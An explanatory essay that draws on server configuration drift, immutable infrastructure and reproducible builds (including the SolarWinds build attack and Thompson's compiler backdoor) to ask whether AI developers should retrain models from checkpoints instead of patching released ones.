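# Golden images, rebuilding from source, and whether AI models should be retrained rather than patched

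## What is a golden image, and what would rebuilding mean for an AI model?

A golden image is a tested master copy of a computer system's disk, from which an operator makes every running copy of that system. The practice comes from large websites and company networks, where one team may look after hundreds of machines that should be identical. A related practice, the reproducible build, lets outsiders check that a finished program came from its published source code. When a released AI model needs changing, its developers face a similar choice between modifying the current model and going back to an earlier stage to remake it.

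### Servers, images and drift

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers over a network, such as requests for web pages. Its operating system, programs and settings are stored on its disk. A disk image is a file that holds the contents of the disk. If you copy that file to a second machine and start the machine, you get a second server that matches the first.

An administrator makes a golden image by setting up one machine exactly as required and saving its disk as the template for future copies, according to TechTarget's *golden image*. Red Hat's *What is a golden image?* lists "master image", "clone image" and "baseline image" as other names, and advises administrators to test an image before launching anything from it.

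Suppose a shop runs its website on four web servers, all started from one golden image, with a load balancer that shares out incoming visitors among them. The team also keeps a specification, a set of text files that list what each server should contain. The specification limits each server to 50 open connections to the shop's database at once. One day the third server runs out of connections and the site starts to fail. An engineer logs in to that server and raises its limit to 200, and the site recovers, but nobody updates the specification or the golden image.

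On Saturday everything works. But one server now has a limit of 200 and the other three have a limit of 50, so the specification is correct only for those three. Some months later the team replaces the third server with a fresh copy from the image. The limit drops back to 50 and the outage returns, and the colleagues who deal with it may never have heard about the first one. IBM's *What is configuration drift?* describes a worse case, in which the load balancer has been sending extra visitors to the server with the higher limit, so the replacement crashes under traffic that the other servers never handled.

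Engineers call this configuration drift, meaning unrecorded differences that build up between a running system and its specification, or between systems meant to be identical. Morris (2012), in *Configuration Drift*, described servers growing more and more different over time through manual changes and "general entropy". Martin Fowler's *Phoenix Server* (2012) defines drift as ad hoc changes that nobody writes down. *Configuration Drift*, from FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, notes that the individual changes are often legitimate. The engineer in the example was right to raise the limit on Friday night. The trouble arose because nobody then added the change to the specification.

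Immutable infrastructure is the practice of replacing a deployed server whenever a change is needed, instead of modifying it. Chad Fowler coined the term in a 2013 blog post, according to O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure*, which adds that no standard definition existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rules out updates, security patches and configuration changes on running systems in *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure*, though elsewhere it accepts patching in place where replacement is not viable. CNCF's *Immutable Infrastructure*, a glossary entry from a foundation for cloud software, mentions that some operators enforce the rule with automated processes that overwrite unauthorized changes or with systems that don't allow any changes.

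Under this rule the engineer would have changed the limit in the specification, made a new image, tested it, started four new servers from it and moved the visitors to them. The old image would have stayed in storage in case the new servers had problems. The shop's orders would have been safe, provided they were kept on a separate machine; Martin Fowler's *Immutable Server* (2013) warns that disposable servers often hold data that must be kept. This takes longer than editing one line, but operators accepted the delay because patched machines kept ending up in states nobody could explain.

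The rule doesn't specify how to make the new image. The team can start a machine from the old image, change the limit, run the tests and save the disk again, which is roughly the procedure in *Immutable Server*. Or it can start from a bare operating system, follow the whole written specification, and save the result. Neither method changes a running server. If the old image contains an unrecorded edit, only the first method carries it into the new image.

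### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The calculation runs through a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights. For most purposes, the files that store these weights are the model, and the program that runs them is short by comparison.

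Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The training program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the real text, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch.

The part of the program that makes these adjustments, the optimizer, usually keeps some information from one step to the next. An example in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, uses a method called momentum. The optimizer keeps a running total *m* for each weight *w*, and these totals are called the optimizer state. At every step, the program calculates *g*, the rate at which the error would rise if *w* rose a little. The optimizer replaces *m* with 0.9*m* + *g*, then subtracts 0.001*m* from *w*. Each adjustment therefore depends on past batches as well as the current one, and two networks with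 the same weights but different values of *m* would be adjusted differently after processing the same text.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. It must also include the optimizer state if training is to resume exactly. Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Saving and Loading Models* that a checkpoint for resuming training is often two to three times larger than the model alone. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and they often keep the ones from the end of each major stage.

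Models are trained in two major stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a huge and varied collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and facts but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the desired behavior. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training program rewards good ones and penalises bad ones.

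In practice, each stage has parts. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models whose developers published their data and methods as well as the weights. Initial pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A "midtraining" part followed with 100 billion tokens, then another with 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The later parts favor material such as mathematics and code, to prepare for post-training. Because nearly all of the tokens are used in initial pretraining, a developer who can restart from the end of it doesn't have to process most of them again.

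The training recipe is everything that defines a training run: the code, the data, the order of the data, the settings, the random seeds and the software versions. (A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate random-looking choices, such as the starting weights.) *Olmo 3* uses "recipe" more narrowly, for the data and method of a single stage. This report uses the wider sense because changing any of these items can change the final weights.

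### Four ways to change a released model

Suppose a developer learns, months after release, that its model gives bad advice about a common medicine. The engineers trace the problem to a batch of faulty examples in the post-training data. They have four options.

1. Continued training. They make the next release by training the current released model further, in this case on corrected examples. The faulty batch has already had its effect on the weights, and the new training has to undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes updates of this kind as a common way to keep large models current without repeating pretraining.

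2. Rollback. They serve an earlier stored model again, without any training. If that model predates the faulty batch, the bad advice goes away, and so does every improvement the developer has made since.

3. Retraining from a checkpoint. They go back to a stored earlier state, such as the base model, and train forward from it with a corrected recipe, leaving the faulty batch out. The released weights play no part in the new model.

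4. Full rebuild. They train again from random initial weights. For a fault in post-training data this looks extravagant. If the faulty text had come early in pretraining, though, there might be no useful checkpoint from before it.

Some published models show what going back to a checkpoint involves. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to language models, compares several models descended from one stored base model, Olmo 3 7B. One line of post-training aims at explicit reasoning, another aims at conversation, and a third applies reinforcement learning directly, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The developers pretrained the base model once, then trained forward from the same saved weights with a different recipe for each line. A developer correcting a fault would also return to the saved weights and train forward with a repaired recipe.

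The options lie on a continuum. Retraining from a checkpoint saved in the last days before release differs little from continued training, while retraining from one saved on the second day of pretraining is nearly a full rebuild. How far back to go depends on where in training the fault arose and which checkpoints still exist.

### Weights as an image, the recipe as source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that the computer runs. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* applies these terms to neural networks. It treats the dataset and the network's design as the source code, training as compiling, and the finished network as the binary.

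Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, makes the same comparison but lists many more sources: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during the run, the software and the hardware. Together they determine the weights, and no single one is enough to reconstruct the model. This list is close to the training recipe defined above, with the hardware added.

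So stored weights resemble an image, and the recipe resembles source code, or the specification from which an operator builds an image. A rollback needs only the stored weights. Inkawhich notes that to run a model later, a developer has to save only its learned parameters, along with the code that defines the network. A full rebuild needs the recipe but not the old weights. Retraining from a checkpoint needs the stored state and the recipe for everything that came after it. Continued training starts from the current weights and new data, so a developer who had lost the original recipe could still do it. Anyone who downloads a model whose developer published only the weights can likewise keep old versions and train the newest one further, but cannot rebuild it.

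A model's weights, however, do not ordinarily change while people use it. Every machine that serves the model runs from a copy of the same files, and developers update the model by replacing those files. In that sense AI developers already practice immutable infrastructure, even when they continue training an existing model. The nearest equivalent for servers is starting a machine from the old image, modifying it, testing it and saving a new image. Any argument against continued training based on server operators' experience therefore has to rest on their further practice of building each image from source.

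The case for rebuilding may not carry over to models even then. The engineer's edit on Friday night did its damage because nobody recorded it, whereas a careful developer can fully record every round of continued training. Rebuilding a server from its specification also usually takes minutes, while pretraining a model takes weeks or months. But an engineer who suspects a server can open its settings file and read the number 200. Nobody can read a model's weights that way to find what an earlier round of training left behind, so returning to a known state might be more valuable for models than for servers.

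The question is whether what operators learned about servers gives AI developers a reason to retrain from stored checkpoints and recorded recipes instead of continuing to train the released model. The answer may well depend on the option. A rollback requires only that somebody kept a good earlier model. Retraining from the end of pretraining requires a sound checkpoint and a usable record of post-training. A full rebuild requires the whole recipe and the computing time to run it again, and its value depends on how closely the second model would resemble the first.

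## Why did operators start replacing servers instead of patching them?

Administrators were copying whole disks long before anyone proposed leaving the copies unmodified. In the 1980s, at the first LISA conference for system administrators, Ken Stone described setting up workstations by cloning a disk, making a few edits to each copy and sending out later updates over the network. Evard (1997), in *An Analysis of UNIX System Configuration*, found several very large sites still using almost the same method.

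Evard talked with about thirty groups of administrators. One of them, at a Fortune 100 company, looked after 1,000 Sun workstations and built new ones by copying a set of master hard drives. The group documented every change to the masters but still had trouble, because it had to handle more and more operating system versions, disk sizes and types of computer, and the company kept reorganizing. Cloning suited uniform hardware. *A Web-Based Backup/Restore Method for Intel-based PC's* (Barnett, McPeek and colleagues, 1997) describes restoring identical images to sets of identical PCs, but PCs that differed needed a second method.

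Even on identical hardware, cloning only gave the machines a common starting point, and people went on changing them afterwards. In *Bootstrapping an Infrastructure*, Traugott and Huddleston (1998) tried to control those later changes. They had spent four years running computers for financial trading floors, typically 300 to 1,000 machines at a time. Each installation had a "gold server" that held the master copies of settings, patches and scripts, and the other machines contacted it regularly to fetch updates. Administrators were never to log in to a machine to change it. They changed the gold server and let the change spread. Traugott and Huddleston blamed drift on the usual alternative, sending commands to many machines as the need arose. Drift created more repair work, and because administrators did the repairs with the same tools, the machines drifted further.

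A gold server differs from a golden image, though, because the machines that depended on it still changed while they ran. The rule only controlled where those changes came from.

### Traugott and Brown's argument from order

Four years later, Traugott and Brown (2002) tried to explain why this had worked. In *Why Order Matters*, they sorted all methods of managing computers into divergence, convergence and congruence, and gave a quick way to recognize each.

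Running machines diverge when they drift from the baseline their administrators had in mind. Operators can detect this by asking how staff change a running machine, how they add the same change to the build for new machines, and how they apply it to machines that were down at the time. If the answers differ, the machines are probably diverging. The engineer who raised the shop's connection limit on Friday night could answer only the first question.

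Under convergence, an automatic tool repeatedly compares chosen parts of each machine with a specification and corrects any that differ. The specification doesn't cover the rest of the machine. If the staff can readily say how many files the tool manages, and the number is a few hundred or fewer, they are probably practicing convergence.

Congruence requires running machines to fully match a complete description of their disks, excluding users' data and logs. The test is how the staff would rebuild their oldest, most complex machine if it were destroyed. At a congruent site, a program could replay years of administrators' work unattended in an hour, and the staff would need backups only for users' data.

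Traugott and Brown describe a disk by the procedure that produces it, which is a starting image followed by every later change in order, because nobody could write out the disk's contents bit by bit in a readable form. Their tool, ISconf, keeps this procedure as a journal. Each machine records which entries it has carried out, and a new machine starts from the image and runs all of them. Once setting up a new machine this way took about forty minutes, they would build one more and save its disk as the next starting image. Their example has starting images from February 1997, July 1998 and January 1999. The newer images only saved time, since a machine with the 1997 image could still reach the 1999 state by replaying the journal. If somebody could replay a model's training recipe, a checkpoint would likewise only save time.

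From this experience, they predicted that the cheapest way to keep two hosts (computers on a network) behaving identically is always to make the same changes to both in the same order.

Suppose the shop starts two servers, X and Y, from one image and needs two new programs on each, one to print invoices and one to resize photographs. Each program comes as a package, a bundle of files that an installer copies into place. Both packages include the same shared library, a file of routines that several programs can use, but the invoice package has version 1 and the photo package has version 2. Each installer writes its version to the same location, overwriting any copy already there. The team installs the invoice package first on X and the photo package first on Y.

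| Step | Server X | Server Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | no library | no library |
| First change | invoice package, library version 1 | photo package, library version 2 |
| Second change | photo package, library version 2 | invoice package, library version 1 |
| A month later: new checkout page that needs version 2 | works | fails |

After the second change, both servers have the same list of installed packages. If the two programs work with either version of the library, both servers pass the same tests. The difference shows up a month later, when the team installs a checkout page that uses a routine found only in version 2.

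Hart and D'Amelia (2002), in *An Analysis of RPM Validation Drift*, found conflicts of this kind in real Red Hat Linux packages. Packages installed different versions of the same libraries, and the final state of the system depended on the order of installation. Traugott and Brown add that the order could matter even when neither package listed the other as a requirement, so an administrator might have no warning.

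They argue more generally that if instruction set B replaces any part of set A, a machine that loads A and then B differs from one that loads B and then A. Order doesn't matter when two changes affect separate parts of the system. However, inspection and testing can reveal an overlap but can't rule one out. Trying every order is impractical because *M* changes have *M*! possible orders. Eight changes have 40,320, which would take 4.6 years to try at an hour for each build and test, and one of their own sequences had 121 steps. The easiest order to trust is therefore the one somebody has already tested. In a neural network, changes always overlap because every batch of training data adjusts the same weights.

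The checkout page also shows why they compare disks instead of behavior. Two machines may behave identically today but differ in files that no program has used yet, and the next change may depend on one of those files. An administrator can also describe a disk completely, because it is finite, but can't test the machine on every possible input. If the same reasoning holds for models, equal test scores are weak evidence that two models will respond the same way to further training.

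### When a tool changes the machine it runs on

Another problem is that administration tools usually run on the machines they change and depend on those machines' operating systems, libraries and settings. When a tool changes any of these, it can affect how it carries out its next instruction, or prevent itself from carrying it out at all. Traugott and Brown call this a circular dependency.

In their example, cfengine, a widely used convergence tool, upgrades itself on hundreds of machines. The old version has to fetch its instructions, install the new program, generate a pair of security keys, fetch settings written for the new version, and update the scripts that start the tool. If the old program tries to run the new settings, it fails. If the scripts change too early, cfengine may stop running, and then nobody can use it to repair the damage. Copying a whole disk image doesn't depend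 on the software being replaced, since the machine usually runs from memory or a network disk while its own disk is overwritten.

Overlapping changes are also hard to undo. Uninstalling the photo package from server X doesn't bring back version 1 of the library, because the installer overwrote it. Traugott and Brown regard restoring a full earlier copy as the only safe way to go back.

However, they had no objection to making planned changes on a running machine, and ISconf did so for years. They wanted changes to start from a known state and follow a tested, recorded order. They called for a rebuild when a machine departed from its description for no known reason, because nobody can then be sure what else has changed. They advised treating this like a security breach, by correcting the cause and then rebuilding. By this standard, a developer could keep training a released model and still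 practice congruence if the record of every round was good enough to replay. The argument for going back to a known state is stronger when the developer can't account for the model's current one.

Traugott and Brown's advice also complicates the case for retraining. They warn against editing old journal entries once machines have carried them out, and recommend adding a corrective change at the end instead. A developer who returns to a checkpoint and retrains without a faulty batch is editing an old entry. Every later training step then starts from different weights than before, so tests of the original sequence no longer show whether the new one works.

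Traugott and Brown present their theory as a thought experiment and say they have not proved it. They report excellent results on many thousands of hosts, but give no failure counts for the different methods. Their cost graph shows automation paying for itself five months after a site begins introducing it, assuming 300 hosts and 2% growth a month. They calculated that figure from typical values, though they say it agrees with sites they had converted. The graph compares congruence only with manual administration, so it doesn't show whether congruence is cheaper than convergence.

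Luke Kanies, who had rewritten ISconf and used it in production, was unconvinced. *ISconf* (Kanies, 2003) described sequences that passed every test and then failed on other machines, in one case because of the length of a machine's name. A script for mirroring disks worked until Sun began selling servers with a different type of disk. ISconf's rules did not let Kanies correct the script, because nobody knew whether a corrected version would work when someone rebuilt an older machine. The faulty version had to stay in the journal beside its replacement. Faulty versions accumulated for years, and administrators were tempted to break the rules and delete them. Kanies eventually ran ISconf from within cfengine, using ISconf for work that had to happen in order and cfengine to check things like file permissions, and concluded that the two approaches did not conflict.

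### The case for repairing machines in place

Mark Burgess began writing cfengine in 1993. In *Configuration Management* (2006), he recalled a 2001 workshop where Traugott told him he was wrong, and a discussion that "almost became an argument". Burgess later decided that neither of them had been wrong.

Burgess's case for convergence starts from the fact that administrators often don't know what state a machine is in when it fails. A list of steps that assumes a known start may go wrong after one unexpected change. His *Testable System Administration* compares convergence to satellite navigation. The driver enters a destination, and the device works out a new route whenever a road is closed. Similarly, an administrator can tell cfengine that a web server's list of modules must include one module and exclude another that is insecure. Cfengine corrects that list and leaves the rest of the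 file alone. Running it again does no harm, and if someone later puts the insecure module back, the next run removes it.

Burgess criticized "golden master servers that are to be worshipped" by hundreds of clones. He saw cloning as a return to the production line, and thought better technology should make variety cheaper to manage. *Testable System Administration* compares wiping and reinstalling a faulty machine to tearing down a building to change a lightbulb. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, where he debated two supporters of replacement, he asked whether anyone would buy a new car because of a flat tire. He also compared prebuilt images to microwave dinners because their contents are hard to see. He argued that an auditor can check whether a system meets a standard by comparing it with cfengine's specification, but may have to dig through an image's files for version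 numbers.

Burgess conceded that convergence also had limits. Some results still depend on the order of changes, particularly when those changes create or delete things. The method works cleanly only if each part of a system can change without affecting the others, and he acknowledged that no real operating system meets that condition, partly because packages tie many parts together.

Kief Morris gave the most direct reply in two posts on Martin Fowler's website in June 2013. According to *Configuration Synchronization* (2013), teams that use convergence tools concentrate on the 5% or 20% of a server that matters most to them and leave the rest at its defaults. Each extra item takes work to specify and test, and because the items interact, the work grows faster than their number. A complete specification would also have to name every unwanted file someone might add, and that list is endless.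 So the unmanaged parts keep drifting for as long as the server runs.

A tool configured to keep both packages installed would find them on the shop's two servers, X and Y, and leave the library unchanged. Someone could add the library to the specification, but probably wouldn't think of it until the checkout page failed. Replacing both servers from one image makes the library match even if nobody knows it matters. I think this is the strongest practical argument for replacement.

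A developer who keeps training a released model until it passes a chosen set of tests has a similar problem to an operator using a convergence tool, because the tests cover only some of what the model does.

### From phoenix servers to immutable ones

Martin Fowler had reached a similar view a year before Morris's posts. In *Phoenix Server*, he imagines a certification in which assessors attack a company's data center with a baseball bat and a chainsaw, then time how long the staff take to get everything running again. A "snowflake" server has drifted until it is unlike any other, and a "phoenix" is one that its operators regularly destroy and rebuild. Fowler still saw a use for convergence tools between rebuilds, because correcting a server is usually faster and less disruptive than replacing it.

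Morris went further in *Immutable Server*, arguing that operators who rebuild servers often might as well stop updating running ones. Updates between rebuilds gain them little, and each one risks introducing something nobody has tested.

Chad Fowler's *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013) appeared ten days later and gave immutable infrastructure its name. It describes how a server ages as emergency edits like the one on Friday night pile up and scheduled jobs appear that only one person knows about. Eventually the team is afraid to change the server or replace it. Fowler's remedy was to replace servers instead of changing them, an idea he borrowed from programming languages in which a value never changes after it is created. Many programmers find such values easier to reason about. His company had been moving in this direction for only four months, so the post is better evidence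 that the problem exists than that the remedy works.

### What made replacement cheap, and what it still costs

In 2002, Traugott and Brown observed that administrators who cloned disks later changed the copies by hand because most changes were too minor to justify cloning again. Replacing a physical server's disk also meant taking the server out of service. Virtual machines avoided much of this disruption. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a physical one, and cloud companies rent them out on demand. A team can therefore have the new servers running before it deletes the old ones. Chad Fowler acknowledged that his approach implied some kind of cloud. Mitchell Hashimoto, whose company makes tools for building images, told InfoQ that organizations with their own physical machines would need an automated way to wipe and reload them, which many didn't have.

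Tkachenko's *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* reports how long deployment took at Stitch Fix, an online clothing company. Packaging the code took 3 to 4 minutes, making the image took 7 to 12, and starting the new servers took 5 to 10. Any change, even correcting a small mistake, therefore took 15 to 26 minutes, which Tkachenko admits could be frustrating. Her team reduced the delay by first testing packages in a container, which holds a program and the files it needs but shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. A container started in about a second. These figures come from one company and don't show whether the servers failed less often.

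During an outage, even 15 minutes is a long time. Chad Fowler told InfoQ that his compromise was to allow an emergency edit but mark the edited server for replacement. He had so far done this by hand but planned to automate it. The shop's engineer could then have raised the limit on Friday night, and the mark would have been a reminder that the change would disappear unless someone added it to the specification.

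Data is a harder problem. The shop keeps its orders on a separate server, which it can't simply throw away. Chad Fowler called databases one of his "cheats" and paid Amazon to run them. Tkachenko reports that at Stitch Fix, a program called Chaos Monkey shut down servers at random, up to once a day for each application, so developers soon discovered if they had left data on a server.

Replacement may also destroy evidence. If a program slowly uses up a server's memory over two weeks, and the team replaces its servers every day, nobody will see it fail. Chad Fowler conceded to InfoQ that such faults might become almost invisible, and added, "Maybe that's OK." Hashimoto argued that replacement helps diagnosis, because a new server from the same image will probably show the same fault, and engineers can study it there. Burgess objected that evidence of the cause is lost when the server is thrown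 away. Hashimoto's argument is convincing for faults in the image, but less so for faults that depend on what happened to one server while it ran.

Finally, stored images become outdated. A server started in June from an image saved in March lacks three months of security fixes, so someone has to keep making and testing new images even when the team's own software hasn't changed. If some servers run from the March image and others from a newer one, the servers differ from each other again. Hashimoto warned that this can leave a careless team worse off than it was with a convergence tool.

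Keeping the build instructions instead of the image doesn't entirely solve this. Traugott and Brown repeatedly found that a list of packages that had built a working machine would fail to build another a few weeks later. The list didn't specify versions, and the public servers that supplied the packages had since switched to newer ones.

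## What does a reproducible build prove?

The shop can confirm that its four web servers match their golden image. But if the laptop used to make the image had a virus, all four servers may carry it and still match. To find out whether the image came from the written specification, someone would have to build it again and see whether the result is the same.

Most container images are not reproducible. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that has worked since 2015 on making software builds repeatable, describes a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 code repositories with instructions for building a container image. Only 56% produced an image. Of those, 2.7% gave identical results without changes to the build setup, and about 21% did after Solarin changed it. Container images also have no specified way of identifying their source, according to Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition*, so an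 outsider may not know what to rebuild.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts. Artifacts are the files the build should produce, such as programs, packages or disk images, but usually not logs. The build environment includes compiler and library versions and any settings that affect the result. Whoever claims a build is reproducible decides which of these attributes matter. The project recommends keeping the list short, since other people have to match everything on it.

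### Why two builds of the same source differ

Suppose Ana and Ben each download the source code of the shop's invoice program and compile it on their own computers. Their programs work equally well, but the compiled files differ. The table gives five common reasons.

| What differs | How it changes the file | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The build tool writes today's date into the program | Use a fixed date, normally that of the last change to the source |
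| File order | Ana's disk lists the source files in a different order from Ben's, and the tool processes them in that order | Sort the names first |
| Folder | The compiler records where it found the source, such as a folder named after Ana | Build in a folder with the same name, or make the compiler leave the name out |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler translates the same line into different instructions | Record the exact version and install that one |
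| Parallel work | Several processor cores compile pieces at once, and the tool joins them in the order they finish | Join them in a fixed order |

Many build tools now take the date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the clock. Other causes of differences between builds are harder to spot. Reproducible Builds (2025) mentions a build tool, samurai, that ordered some steps by where its data happened to be stored in memory. In another case, the sound files in GNOME Clocks, an alarm program, came out with different serial numbers. Jeremy Bicha, who reported the fault, fixed it by switching to another audio converter.

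Developers find these differences with diffoscope, which unpacks two files, and any files inside them, and shows where they differ. Another tool, disorderfs, deliberately makes the file system behave inconsistently, so builds that depend on file order fail in testing.

*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) attributes about 15% of reproducibility failures to build dates. According to *Nix* (2026), which reviews those results, environment variables and build IDs each explained another 2.2%, and details of the build machine's operating system explained 1.3%. Together, these four causes explain at most about a fifth of the failures. Developers have to fix many of the others one at a time.

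### How outsiders check a build

Ana and Ben can compare their programs without sending them to each other. Each runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If both of their hashes match the hash of the publisher's download, an attacker would have had to compromise all three builds to tamper with the program.

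Volunteers automate this with a program called rebuilderd, which watches a Linux distribution's official packages, rebuilds each one and reports whether the result matches. (A distribution is an operating system based on Linux, together with thousands of packaged programs.) OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* uses the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that somebody independent has reproduced. A user could then refuse any package that too few rebuilders had confirmed. Debian's *repro-threshold 0.1.2-1* (2026) is an add-on that applies such a threshold in the distribution's installer.

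A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* points out that the only difference may be a date or a user's name, though finding that out can take a lot of work. Even trivial differences are worth fixing, because if a tenth of all packages fail to match for harmless reasons, few people will investigate each failure, and a real attack could go unnoticed.

The user's computer also has to check that it received the file the rebuilders confirmed. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers, the tools that download and install packages, would notice malicious code added by a compromised repository. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

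A newer method avoids the second build. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus run the compiler inside a virtual machine that produces a mathematical proof along with the program. The proof shows that a particular compiler produced the program from a particular source, so nobody else has to recreate the build environment.

### An attack on the build server

In 2020, attackers reached customers of the American software company SolarWinds through the server that compiled its Orion product. Businesses and US government agencies used Orion to manage their networks.

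CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the attackers' program worked. It checked every second whether the server had started to compile Orion. When it had, the program compared one source file's hash with an expected value, probably to avoid causing a build error that developers would investigate. It then replaced the file with a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attackers, and restored the original when the build ended.

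The attackers never modified the stored source code, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong. Checking the digital signature wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because SolarWinds signed the backdoored program and sent it out as a normal update (Krebs on Security, 2021). A valid signature shows that the company released a file, but the company can sign a file without knowing what is in it.

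The attackers rehearsed in October 2019, and the backdoored versions came out between March and June 2020. Nobody detected the backdoor until late that year. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, though SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* describes the targets as a smaller, high-value group that included the federal government.

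David A. Wheeler, who works on software security at the Linux Foundation, argued that reproducible builds counter exactly this kind of attack. A second build on a clean machine would have had a different hash. But a second build on the same server might have matched, because the attackers' program would have replaced the file again. So the builds have to run on machines independent enough that one intruder is unlikely to control them all.

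SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate login credentials, and compares the results. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Caleb Queern of the consultancy KPMG as saying an attacker would need "double the effort" to compromise two environments. Silicon UK's *SolarWinds Unveils New Software Development Process* adds that the company destroys each build environment when its task is finished, much as operators of immutable infrastructure discard old servers. But customers without Orion's source code can't repeat the comparison, so they have to trust the company's account of it.

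### A change that appears in no source code

Separate environments don't help if they all use the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. An attacker can exploit this in four steps.

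1. Add a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates the login program, which checks users' passwords, it must also make the program accept a secret password.
2. Add a second rule. When the compiler translates its own source code, it must insert both rules into the new compiler.
3. Compile this source, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both rules from the source.

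The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler is still corrupted. Anyone who compiles the clean source with it gets another corrupted compiler, because the second rule puts both rules back. The login program's source looks clean too. A model trained on another model's outputs might likewise pick up something its own developer never wrote down.

A reproducible build won't reveal the attack, because the compiler is part of the build environment that everyone has to match. If Ana and Ben both use the corrupted compiler, they get the same corrupted login program and their hashes agree. Ron and Monperrus's proof would also be valid, since that compiler did translate that source.

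Wheeler published an answer, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. The method requires the source code *S* of the suspect compiler *A*, and a second compiler *T* from somewhere else.

1. Compile *S* with *T* to produce a new compiler, *B*. Its file will differ from *A*, because *T* translates programs in its own way. But *B* should do what *S* specifies.
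2. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*, to produce *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, after confirming that *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *S*.

If *A* is a faithful translation of *S*, then *A* and *B* follow the same instructions and must give the same output from the same input, so *C* will match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's two rules and *T* doesn't, *C* won't have them, and *A* and *C* will differ.

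*T* can be slow or old, as long as it compiles *S* correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden change. *S* must also compile reproducibly, because otherwise a harmless date embedded in the output could make *C* differ from *A*. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a compiler used to build much of the world's free software. Some doubt about *T* remains, but an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can repeat the test with a third compiler.

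Another approach, called bootstrapping, avoids relying on an existing compiler. Programmers start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Bressers (2026) introduces bootstrapping in *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton* as a set of challenges that almost nobody thinks about anymore.

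The developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, announced in 2023 that more than 22,000 packages were built in stages from a 357-byte program. That program turns pairs of typed digits into bytes, and later stages add a simple assembler, a basic C compiler, and then old and new versions of GCC. The process still needs a running operating system and an existing program to manage the builds, and an attacker could in principle have corrupted those or the processor. Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, a C compiler that Reproducible Builds described in February 2026, starts from readable source files and any standard Unix command shell. Many such shells exist, so someone can run the process with several and compare the results.

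### How much software meets the standard

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reported that none of the largest Linux distributions required its packages to be reproducible. That changed in May 2026, when *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian would keep new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes its next release, if nobody could reproduce them. It would also block updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. Developers can ask for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem.

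Debian packages go through two tests. The first builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In forky, the next release, 36,485 packages (95.4%) passed on standard PC processors. Another 3.3% built but didn't match, and most of the rest failed to build. The second test uses Debian's record of the original build environment to recreate the package that Debian distributes. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) gives a pass rate of about 98% for packages that work on any type of processor. The new rule relies on this second test. Gevers acknowledged that some people call it easy, but argued that it is the one that matters to users.

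Nix, the package manager behind the NixOS distribution, builds each package in a sealed environment that contains only the inputs its recipe names. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% matched the originals exactly, depending on the snapshot. The match rate tended to rise over time. But the researchers downloaded the source code and tools from Nix's own archive, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if those files had disappeared.

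Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalog of free Android apps, had already confirmed as reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), 83% still built and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the original group passed again. Missing dependencies (other software the apps needed) caused 76% of the build failures. Traugott and Brown had the same trouble when their package lists stopped working after a few weeks.

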